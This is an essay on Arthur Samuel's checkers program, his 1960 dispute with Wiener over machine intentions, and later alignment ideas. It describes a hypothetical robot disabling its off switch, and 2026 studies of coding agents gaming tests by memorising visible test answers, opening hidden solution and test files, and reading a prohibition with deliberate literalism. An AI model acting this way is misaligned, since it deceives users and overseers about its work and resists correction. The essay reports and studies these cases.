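Samuel did not let Alpha change one weight, the one for piece advantage. He gave two reasons, the main one being that this weight set the program's goal. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have counted losing its own pieces as a gain. It would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at that. Samuel later relied on this kind of dependence on the designer when he denied that a machine has intentions of its own.

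A player wins at checkers when the opponent cannot move, regardless of who has more pieces. The program tested for this separately and used piece advantage as a stand-in that it could measure in the middle of a game. In checkers, piece advantage happens to be a good stand-in.

His other, more technical reason is in a footnote. Alpha's corrections were meant to make its score for a position agree with the score it would calculate a little later. A formula that gave every position the same score, such as one that only counted the squares on the board, would never need correcting, but it would not help Alpha choose a move. Samuel wrote that the compulsory term for piece advantage prevents such a formula.

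Fixing one weight makes it less likely that the formula will become empty again, but does not rule it out. If some combination of the other features happened to track the number of pieces, Alpha could give that combination a weight that cancelled the fixed term. The program did sometimes get worse with practice, which was why Samuel had the rule about black marks. He took these bad spells to mean that Alpha had reached a formula that no small change could improve, although a much better one existed. Alpha's scores may instead have come to agree with one another while having less and less to do with winning.

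### How well it played

The program started with the rules, a sense of direction, a fixed weight for pieces and a list of features whose importance it had to learn. Samuel chose not to add standard openings or other human advice. He reported that the program learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of machine play.

Progress was uneven. In the first 28 games of self-play Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and bad play by its opponent easily misled it. Fairly good amateurs who tried it about two thirds of the way through found it "tricky but beatable". After Samuel made the corrections more cautious, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a new series. It played well in the middle of the game, where rote learning had been weak. But its openings were poor, and after 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

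Wiener had already cited such victories in 1960. He added in *God and Golem* that Samuel should have beaten the program easily if he had foreseen all its habits. Instead, it beat him fairly consistently for a long time.

This is a good reply to the claim that designers foresee everything, but it does not show that learning was responsible. A program with fixed rules can also beat the person who wrote it by checking thousands of positions that the person has no time to check. Samuel said that his own program played a fairly interesting game before it had learned anything. His second series of tests provides better evidence. After 13 or 14 games, many of the features turned out to have started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting advantages as drawbacks and vice versa. It corrected these signs through play, which made its weights for those features better than the ones it started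 with.

Samuel was also easy to beat. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), the second of his two main papers, describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player". According to Wiener, Samuel took some further instruction, practised, and began to beat the program again. This fits Bigelow's way of putting the question, which suggests that whichever of the two is learning faster at the time will have the lead.

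The program's reputation far exceeded its results against better players. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later developed Chinook, a far stronger checkers program. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and that the game was level until Nealey made an elementary mistake on his sixteenth move. The program then made a serious mistake, but Nealey failed to take advantage of it. In a six-game rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

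Schaeffer writes that in 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and his challenger Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel remembered the contest with Hellman as taking place in 1965, with four losses by post and a draw in one hurried game over the board.

Samuel knew that the program was limited by its features, which were still the ones that he and the experts he consulted had been able to put into words. The experts were mostly unable to explain what they knew. In 1967 he listed the program's inability to invent new features among its most glaring defects, and he reported no progress on it. He was more pessimistic in a later draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). By then he had found that even players well short of master strength could discover the program's blind spots and steer it towards them.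 He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had much merit. He also pointed out that people learn partly by having experts explain their reasoning, and that his program never had, although Turing had asked for a channel of that kind thirty years before.

### Moves that nobody taught

A machine that beats its programmer shows modest originality if the programmer is a mediocre player. A stronger test is whether it finds something that the best people in the field did not know but accept as right once they have seen it.

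Backgammon provided a clear case in the 1990s. TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, learned much as Alpha had, by playing against itself and adjusting its earlier estimates to match its later ones. It differed from Alpha in two ways. It corrected its estimates against the actual result of each game, so Tesauro did not need to hold a weight fixed to keep them tied to winning. It also used a neural network, which could form combinations of features that he had not listed. The later versions trained on 1.5 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about four hundred years. This largely settles Bigelow's question in the machine's favour. TD-Gammon came to play certain opening positions differently from the leading human players of the time, who analysed its moves and then changed their own play to match.

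Some forgotten player may have tried those backgammon openings before. There is less room for doubt in mathematics, where AI systems solved open problems in 2026. Nobody could have built the solutions into the machines, because nobody knew them. People did supply much else, including the mathematics the systems learned from and the standard of what counts as a proof. In Lovelace's terms, they knew how to order a search for a proof, but they did not know the proof.

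## Samuel's reply: a machine has no intentions of its own

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that gave Wiener his best evidence, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will, in a passage quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In the version given by Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, the sentence continues, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

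The remark about magic was a jab at Wiener's fables. Writers often introduced the subject with such stories. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as examples of an ancient fear. But Wiener mostly told such stories to make a point about literal-mindedness, and the broom that nearly drowns the apprentice also has no will of its own.

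Samuel worked for IBM, which had an interest in calming the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper page from that year with a headline about IBM experts who say electronic brains offer "no threat". IBM's interest is a reason to check Samuel's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The argument

Samuel did not deny that machines can outdo their designers. A car goes faster than the person who designed it can run, he pointed out, and it is dangerous too. He objected to the further idea that a machine could have purposes that are not ours. His case runs roughly as follows:

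1. A machine does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Apart from the occasional malfunction, then, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in.
3. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from the programmer's by rules that the programmer specified.
4. Learning changes none of this, because a procedure for learning is itself a set of such rules.
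5. So the machine has no will of its own.
6. So it is no threat to humanity.

The conclusion is plainest in Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He begins the abstract by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also rejects Wiener's older worry about jobs there, predicting that AI will reduce technological unemployment.

Samuel's point about learning was a reply to Wiener, who had sorted machines into levels that he compared to Bertrand Russell's logical types. On the lowest level, a machine plays by a fixed policy. On the next, the policy improves with learning, and a higher level might decide how much of the past to keep learning from. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels engineers could build. Samuel accepted the levels. He agreed that a program might change its own rules, or change the way it changes them, and that one machine might even design a better one.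 But he thought that a machine would do these things only after somebody had told it how, and that no number of levels would give it a will.

### What "put in" means

Suppose a machine starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it takes ten steps and never goes above 40, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232. This raises the question of whether the person who wrote the rule put 9,232 into the machine.

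The answer is yes in that the number follows entirely from the rule and the starting point, but no in that whoever wrote the rule may have had no idea that 27 would behave so differently from 26. Turing had already criticized the assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

Samuel's premise is true if "put in" covers all the consequences of what people put in, foreseen or not, but then it gives no assurance that people will like what comes out. The premise would be reassuring if "put in" covered only what the programmer had in mind, but Samuel's own program is a counterexample. When it was winning, it took longer than necessary to finish the game because its scores did not favor a quicker win. Samuel had built in this delay without meaning to, and the program was not malfunctioning.

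Wiener had anticipated the problem. He complained that people hear "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it" and take it to mean that they can interfere with the machine at any time and change its policy. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Wiener conceded that, in principle, we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build, but he worried about how long that would take. His worry depends only on consequences that the makers have not yet worked out, and Samuel's reply doesn't address those.

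Some of what goes into a learning machine may also come from someone other than its programmer. A checkers program that practises against itself has only its programmer's rules to go on, but a gun that learns a pilot's habits gets part of its aiming rule from the pilot, against the pilot's wishes. Samuel could correctly answer that the programmer programmed the gun to collect this information, but the programmer still didn't know what the information would be.

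### Whose intentions are they?

Samuel conceded more to Wiener with the phrase "subsidiary intentions" than he seems to have noticed. Wiener had written that the designer of a learning machine loses sight of the "real tactical intentions" behind many of its operations. Samuel put "intentions" in quotation marks, but he too thought a machine could arrive at intermediate aims that nobody had listed for it. The two men disagreed about whether such aims were still the programmer's.

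Suppose a general orders an officer to hold a town, and the officer blows up the only bridge into it. The officer's decision derives from the general's order, and perhaps from rules of tactics the general taught him, but the general did not intend to destroy the bridge. He may never have thought of it, and he may have needed that bridge the following week. He might well be responsible for the loss, since he gave the order and chose the officer, but he can be responsible for it without having intended it.

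So an aim can derive from somebody's intentions without being one of them. We can accept Samuel's premise, which is only that the machine's aims derive from the programmer's. A guarantee that the programmer would approve of the machine's aims would be reassuring, but the premise doesn't provide one.

Writers on AI now call such aims instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued only because they help to reach another goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that some of them would appear in almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system. He wrote that, unless its designers took special care, a robot built only to play chess would try to acquire resources and would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*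 (2012), and brought it to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His list of goals useful for nearly any purpose includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Suppose a robot succeeds nine times in ten if nobody interferes, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its switch alone, its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Suppose also that disabling the switch first rules out the interruption but takes a little time, which lowers the robot's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.89. A robot that ranks its options only by the chance of delivering coffee will disable the switch.

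Samuel's premises about instructions all hold in this case. Someone gave the robot its purpose and a rule for comparing ways to achieve it, and the robot followed both. Disabling the switch is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense.

### Does a useful goal become a real one?

A common objection is that this argument assumes machines have a human motive. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. People want power and want to stay alive because evolution shaped them that way, and a clever machine need not have similar desires. Samuel would surely have agreed. But the coffee robot would try to stay on only because it can't fetch the coffee when switched off, not because it has an urge to survive.

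A better objection accepts that a step would help with almost any goal, but questions how often a machine would take it. The machine must be able to represent the step, have it among its options, and judge that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Samuel's checkers program met neither of the first two conditions. It chose among legal moves, none of which affects the power supply. No matter how much weight it gave to winning, it could not form an aim about its own plug, so Samuel was right not to worry about it.

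Disabling the switch is also risky, because the coffee robot's owner might notice and unplug the robot for good. If the owner notices half the time, tampering lowers the robot's chance of success to about 0.45, and it does better to leave the switch alone. With these numbers, tampering helps only if the chance of discovery is below about 9 per cent. So a useful step need not become a goal the machine acts on, and Omohundro's conclusion does not hold for every machine with a purpose. But this is little reassurance in the case that worried Wiener, because a more capable machine can consider more options and is better at avoiding discovery. The objection is therefore weakest for the machines that could do the most damage.

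Designers can also try to change the machine's purpose. According to the introduction to Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* that we stop building our goals into machines and program them to work out what we want from our behavior. Such a machine might treat a hand reaching for the switch as evidence about what its owner wants. But Samuel described a different kind of machine, one whose programmer specifies the intentions in advance.

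### Magic or mechanism

Samuel argued that anyone who still believed machines have wills must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". He added that his own rebuttal might conceivably have been mechanically determined, but he refused to believe it.

The second option combines the belief that human actions have mechanical causes with the belief that the will is an illusion. Compatibilists such as David Hume think we can accept the first without the second. A woman who crosses the road because she wants a newspaper does so of her own will, unlike a woman whom somebody pushes across. Compatibilists think this difference remains even if her neurons alone produce her desire for the newspaper. In their view, her will is a certain kind of mechanism at work and is not an illusion.

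If that is right, Samuel can't show that a machine has no will just by pointing out that it is a machine. Compatibilism doesn't show that it has one either. Whether it does depends on what it can do, such as weigh reasons, or notice that one of its aims conflicts with another and give it up. The checkers program could do nothing of the kind. It could change how it scored a position, but it couldn't reconsider the aim of winning. So Samuel was right that his program had no will, but the reason was that it lacked these abilities, not that it was a machine.

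Samuel could have made a stronger argument, that machines are different because somebody designed their aims. Some philosophers who reject compatibilism, notably Derk Pereboom, ask us to imagine scientists who manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons his way to the murder they want. The man acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons, yet many people hesitate to blame him, because the scientists seem to be the ones responsible for the crime. Perhaps every machine is in this man's position.

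A compatibilist may reply that none of us chose our genes or our parents, but we still consider our intentions our own. Samuel's case also differs from the story because the scientists know what the man will do, while Samuel did not know which moves his program would make. Those moves turned out to be better than his own. The less a designer foresees, the less the machine resembles the manipulated man, and the harder it is to call its aims the designer's.

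Wiener did not need to settle whether a machine has intentions of its own. In his 1943 paper with Rosenblueth and Bigelow, a homing torpedo has a purpose because it steers towards a final condition, whether or not it has a will. To judge the danger, people on a ship need to know where the torpedo is heading.

### From no will to no threat

In the last step of his argument, Samuel assumes that only something with a will can be a threat. The torpedo is a counterexample, and so are the cars he mentions himself. He must have meant only the threat of machines taking over on their own initiative.

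Samuel had reason to think Wiener was attributing wills to machines. Wiener had written of "the dominance of the machine" and compared learning machines to clever slaves, who have wills and are apt to use them against their masters. If Wiener meant this comparison to explain why machines would disobey, Samuel's objection is a good one. But it rules out only that explanation. A machine can still do great harm by competently pursuing a derived aim before anyone understands that aim.

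Others replied much as Samuel did. Robert Fano, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the 1964 magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, that the computer is never at fault. He compared it to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would ban. The comparison is fair as a claim about blame, but a learning machine, unlike a knife, chooses many of the steps between its owner's decision and the result. Even a responsible owner can therefore get a result from it that no responsible owner would get from a knife.

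Samuel still disagreed strongly with Wiener in March 1981, when he drafted comments on Wiener's 1952 paper for the editor of Wiener's collected works. The earlier of two surviving drafts, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), takes its title from Wiener's paper and already contains the phrase "almost paranoid obsession". Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". In the covering letter, dated the next day, he told the editor how difficult he had found it to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. In an alternative passage in the same file, he complained that Wiener's followers did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

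That complaint does not apply to Wiener, who always held people responsible for what they hand over to a machine. His 1952 remark about our own stupidities, which Samuel liked, also describes a danger, and Wiener never withdrew it.

Wiener's confidence in 1952 had rested on the gap between computers and brains. Samuel acknowledged that chips were rapidly closing this gap, and he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He nevertheless wrote that Wiener's conclusion was "still valid", without giving a new reason. Perhaps he was relying on his 1960 argument.

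The record up to 1981 could hardly have shown whether the fears were justified. Wiener had predicted trouble as machines became more capable and people handed them more decisions. By 1981 computers were common in business, but very few of them learned, and those that did made few decisions. After three decades, Samuel's program still had weaknesses that ordinary players could find.

### Rules that nobody wrote

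In 1960, Samuel allowed for one possible exception. Some researchers hoped to build "neural nets", large collections of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. He wrote that such a net's behaviour would be unpredictable, and so potentially dangerous, because nobody would know its internal connections. He wasn't alarmed, because the largest nets of the time were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he thought that if practical nets ever arrived, people would have to examine them much more closely than he or Wiener had. In 1962, Samuel counted the study of "random nets" as one of the two main approaches to AI.

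Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so they fall under the exception. Each unit in a network multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Programmers decide how to connect the units and write a training procedure. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with more examples. A large network has billions of weights, and no programmer chooses their final values. Samuel's program also set its own weights, but it used only sixteen at a time, each attached to a feature of the board that he had named. He could read the list to see how much weight the program gave each feature.

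Much of Samuel's argument holds despite this change. A network still does nothing until people have written the rules the computer follows to train it. Nothing comes out that was not put in, provided we count the training examples, though there may be far more of these than any person could read.

The premise about subsidiary intentions is the doubtful one, because "derived" can mean two things. The coffee robot's aim of disabling its switch derives from its purpose in the first sense, as a means to an end, since disabling the switch helps it get the coffee. Samuel's program was similar, because he fixed the weight for piece advantage and the program learned what else to value around it. A trained network has no such fixed weight representing its purpose. The training procedure uses a measure of success to adjust the network's weights, and any aims the network ends up with are effects of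 those adjustments. They derive from the programmer's rules in the second sense, as products of a process, and need not be a means to anything the programmer wanted.

Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch coffee in a building where the coffee always stands on a red tray. A robot that has learned to fetch coffee and one that has learned to fetch red trays will score equally well, so the training does not favour the first. The difference appears only when the robot moves to another building and comes back with a red tray of dirty plates. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the measure of success is correct but the system learns a different goal. The programmer did not intend the robot to fetch dirty plates, and nothing in the training code refers to trays. Fetching the plates is not a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense either, because it does not help anybody get coffee.

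## Whether the purpose given to the machine is the one we want

Samuel found it reassuring that people supply a machine's purposes. Wiener agreed that they do, but thought much of the danger came from this, because people are often bad at saying what they want. In his 1960 article, he wrote that we must be sure a machine's purpose is one we "really desire" and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

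That line, now a standard quotation in writing on AI, is the second half of a conditional whose first half describes a machine that acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can usefully interfere once it has started. In *God and Golem*, Wiener pointed out that we usually get what we want by comparing intermediate results with what we expected, so that "the feedback goes through us" and we can turn back. We can then start with a rough idea of the purpose, but it has to be more exact the less chance we have to turn back.

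Wiener blamed bad results on incomplete communication between two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" that are pursuing a common purpose. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, read this as an early description of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of matching a machine's goals to values that people can hardly put into words.

### What the orders left out

The father in "The Monkey's Paw" asks for £200 without adding that his son should stay alive, because no father would think he had to say so.

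In the rest of the story, as Wiener retold it, the parents use their second wish to have their son back, and his ghost knocks at the door. They have corrected the first wish's omission but failed to specify that he return alive. They use the last wish to send the ghost away, and are left with the £200 but without their son. Adding each condition after its absence has done harm is a poor method when the harm is permanent.

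Wiener's next case was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. Its builders could not train it on real nuclear wars, since humanity would probably be destroyed before there had been enough of them. They would have to use a war game, which needs a rule for deciding who has won. If the rule does not match what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

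Suppose the game awards a point for each enemy missile base destroyed and deducts a point for each base lost. A side that destroys 90 enemy bases and loses 60 of its own scores 30, while a side that stays at peace scores 0. Cities do not affect the score, so a machine that learns to raise it will learn to start the war.

In 1964 Wiener added that the machine will disregard its own side's survival unless the definition of victory explicitly includes it. He also doubted that the people writing the definition would be neutral. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so people could only guess at the damage, and those who guessed low could pass for patriots. If such a war were unwinnable, generals and missile companies would have much less to do. The people defining victory may therefore have reasons to leave something out, whereas the father in the story only forgot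 to mention something he cared about.

### Ninety thousand bottles

The third case is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gave no other figures, but suppose the factory makes 1,500 bottles a day and sells 1,000. The unsold stock grows by 500 bottles a day and reaches 90,000 after 180 days. By the stated measure, the factory performs perfectly throughout, because 1,500 bottles a day is the most it can make.

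Telling the machine to maximise profit instead could still bankrupt the owner, because ordinary accounts can show a profit while he is losing cash. Suppose each bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 14. Over the 180 days the owner spends $27,000 and takes in $25,200, so he is $1,800 short. But ordinary accounts charge against sales only the cost of the bottles sold, which is $18,000, and list the unsold bottles as an asset worth $9,000. They therefore show a profit of $7,200. A machine that maximised this figure would have no reason to make fewer bottles.

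Maximum output is a sensible purpose when bottles are scarce. Wiener observed that many dangers used to lie in only one direction. Where hunger is the main threat, producing more food is safe, and nobody needs to say how much is too much. Once there is plenty, overproduction and waste become problems too. He also thought that people's partial ideas of their own purposes had done little harm in the past only because they lacked the technical means to carry them out fully. A factory that can make only 900 bottles a day cannot produce a huge surplus, even if its owner tells it to maximise output.

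### Only what somebody can score

In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that a machine can learn a task by the methods of the checkers program only if the task has "a clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". Checkers has one, since nobody who knows the rules can doubt who has won. He contrasted it with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. No player could learn a successful policy for that game, because winning it has no meaning.

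A machine needs a clear test of success to learn a task, and this requirement helps to produce the problem about purposes. Someone who wants a machine to learn a task without such a test, such as defending a country wisely, must either give up or substitute a related goal that a machine can score. They will choose the substitute largely because it is easy to score, and only partly because it tracks what they want. Learning then raises the machine's score on the substitute, even where the substitute diverges from the original purpose, and the rising score does not show the divergence.

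A good translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gave its own readers, which is hard to test. In his discussion of machine translation, Wiener suggested an easier test, in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish, another translates it back, and a reader of English compares the result with the original. He called this criterion necessary but perhaps not sufficient. It isn't sufficient, because two machines that leave the text in English would always pass.

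Wiener's solution was to make an expert human translator the critic, who would teach the machine much as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. He expected machines that need a human arbiter to have far more uses than machines that can do without one. Developers now train language models partly in this way, by having people compare a model's answers and adjusting the model towards the ones those people prefer. A human critic can judge work without a formal rule for what is good, but the machine is then scored on the critic's approval, which is also a substitute for good work. A critic may approve of a fluent translation that is wrong. Wiener also pointed out that there are no experts in nuclear war to act as critics.

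### Russell's version

Stuart Russell put the argument in mathematical terms in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If we care about one of those, the result may be very bad.

Suppose a factory has ten units of effort to divide between output and safety. The owner tells the machine to maximise output, but he values output multiplied by safety, since he wants both.

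| Effort on output | Effort on safety | Stated objective | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The machine moves effort away from safety because effort spent there makes no bottles. Starting from an even split, a weak optimiser that gets only as far as 6 units of effort on bottles raises its score by 20 per cent and reduces what the owner values by 4 per cent. A strong one doubles its score and reduces what he values to zero. The stated objective contains the same mistake in both cases. The example is a numerical illustration of Wiener's remark that technical limitations used to protect us.

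Russell wrote "often" because the result depends on how the variables are connected. Here, output and safety compete for the same effort. If a neglected variable competes with nothing in the objective, the machine has no reason to change it. If accidents stopped production, the machine would maintain safety without being told to. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models a world with limited resources and gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective without limit eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. It also finds that people do better if they can revise the objective as they go, which is what Wiener meant by letting the feedback go through us.

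### A machine that is unsure what we want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell's remedy is a machine that infers people's preferences from their behaviour. It aims only to satisfy those preferences, and it starts out uncertain what they are. Russell and his colleagues had already described this mathematically in 2016, as a game in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows what it is.

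A machine running the bottle factory on this plan might start with equal probabilities that the owner wants as many bottles as possible and that he wants only as many as he can sell. It might also assume that an owner who wants maximum output slows the production line on 10 per cent of days, and one who cares about sales on 80 per cent. If the owner then slows the line, Bayes's rule raises the probability that he cares about sales from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to ask before it does anything irreversible and, as Russell's group argued with a model called the off-switch game, to let people switch it off.

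The weak points are the figures of 10 and 80 per cent, which are assumptions about how owners act that behaviour alone cannot supply. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes, and that favouring the simplest explanation does not settle which is right. A man who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, but he may also be a good player who wants to lose. So somebody also has to specify for the machine how people make mistakes. If owners of both kinds slow the line equally often, because they all have to make repairs, a slowdown is no evidence of which kind an owner is, but the machine will still be 89 per cent sure.

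The machine also cannot learn a purpose that is missing from the possible purposes it selects from. If these are only output and sales, it will never conclude that the owner also wants to keep the river clean, just as Samuel's program could not take account of a feature missing from its list.

Russell acknowledges that people disagree with one another and change their minds, and that it may be easier for a machine to change their preferences than to satisfy them. Some people's behaviour is also a bad guide to how anyone should act. Berberich and Diepold propose that machines learn by imitating moral exemplars, but someone would still have to choose the exemplars.

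A machine with a fixed purpose is no better in any of these respects, and it cannot find out that its purpose is wrong. So the objections do not favour going back to fixed purposes. The practical difficulty is more serious, because engineers cannot write such an aim directly into a neural network. They can train the network to act as if it were unsure of people's preferences, but it may have learned something else.

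### A wrong measure and a wrong goal

One way people can fail to give a machine the purpose they want is by choosing the wrong measure of success. The machine then satisfies the measure without doing what they meant. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when it arises in training. In a well-known example published in 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. Its boat kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players did.

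The other failure is goal misgeneralisation, as with the robot that learned to fetch red trays instead of coffee. In the classic experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) used a video game called CoinRun. The program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program was still good at jumping over obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues mention a similar case from medicine, in which a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

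We can tell these failures apart by checking how the measure would score the bad behaviour. The circling boat scores highly, so its designers need a better measure. A program that runs past the coin scores nothing, so the measure is fine, and the designers need more varied training levels, with the coin in places other than the end. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because one could argue that the training levels were part of the instructions, and that levels in which the coin never moves don't make it clear that the coin is the goal.

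Specification gaming has features of both Wiener's Monkey's Paw machine and his djinnee, so it can't be matched with the first alone, leaving the second for goal misgeneralisation. The boat is literal-minded, but it found its lagoon by learning, and in 1954 Wiener had reserved literal-mindedness for machines that do not learn. By 1964 he had dropped this restriction and expected machines that learn to be "similarly literal-minded". His war machine is both a monkey's paw and a djinnee, because it sticks to the letter of its orders and finds ways to carry them out that nobody foresaw.

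The other match is looser, because Wiener said only that the djinnee need not decide as we would have decided. This covers the program that runs past the coin, but also the boat and even a good chess move that the programmer would have missed. He did not describe a machine that has the right criterion and learns something else from it. He wrote in *God and Golem* that a machine told to win will bring its owner victory if it brings anything. CoinRun is a counterexample, because the researchers set the program to play for coins and it learned to reach the right-hand wall skilfully instead.

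### Reward hacking in current models

Much of the evidence about machines given the wrong measure of success now comes from computer programming. Language models working as coding agents write, run and revise programs largely on their own. They produce more code than anyone can read, so their users rely on automatic tests, which provide the clear criterion that Wiener required.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents thirty tasks, ranging from a small data reader to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers withheld other tests, which combined the same features as real use would and required nothing beyond the written instructions. They counted the difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking.

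In one task the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A search procedure generated many attempts and kept the one that scored best on the visible tests. One attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Another was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, so the search procedure kept it. Ashby had argued that a designer who can tell success from failure can leave the rest to selection, but in this task the visible score was a bad test of success.

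Such blatant cases were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores, which suggests that much of what Zhao and colleagues call reward hacking is lack of skill. Either way, the visible score misled the user. More thorough visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. They cut it from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

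Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured something closer to deliberate cheating. For each of 89 programming tasks, they put the official solution and the tests in a folder where the agent could find them. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. They ran five models, all current in the summer of 2026, once on each task under each of five sets of instructions. Here are four of those sets, with the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the files.

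| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general request not to cheat roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but with only one run per task, the rise could be chance. Precise prohibitions worked much better, but as Roth and colleagues point out, people can issue one only if they already know the loophole. The father had the same problem with the paw, because he didn't know which condition to add to his wish.

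The first column is hard to interpret. A readme file in the folder was meant as a sign to keep out, but its text only explains what the files are for, so an agent that reads them may have broken no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 openly told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. At the other extreme, GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents and had already run the files in it. It reasoned that "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run," taking the instruction as literally as the monkey's paw takes a wish.

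How often models cheat depends a lot on the test. Roth and colleagues tried four of the five models on two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks in one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, and on at most 2 per cent in the other. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates ran from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. The result for Claude Opus 5 in the table is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. Roth and colleagues and *Coding or Cheating?* both found more cheating on harder tasks, where an honest attempt is less likely to succeed.

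### When the measure becomes the goal

A model can also learn to aim for a high score from the grader, whatever process scores its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, this model behaves just like one that aims to do what they intend. The two goals coincide in training, as reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall did.

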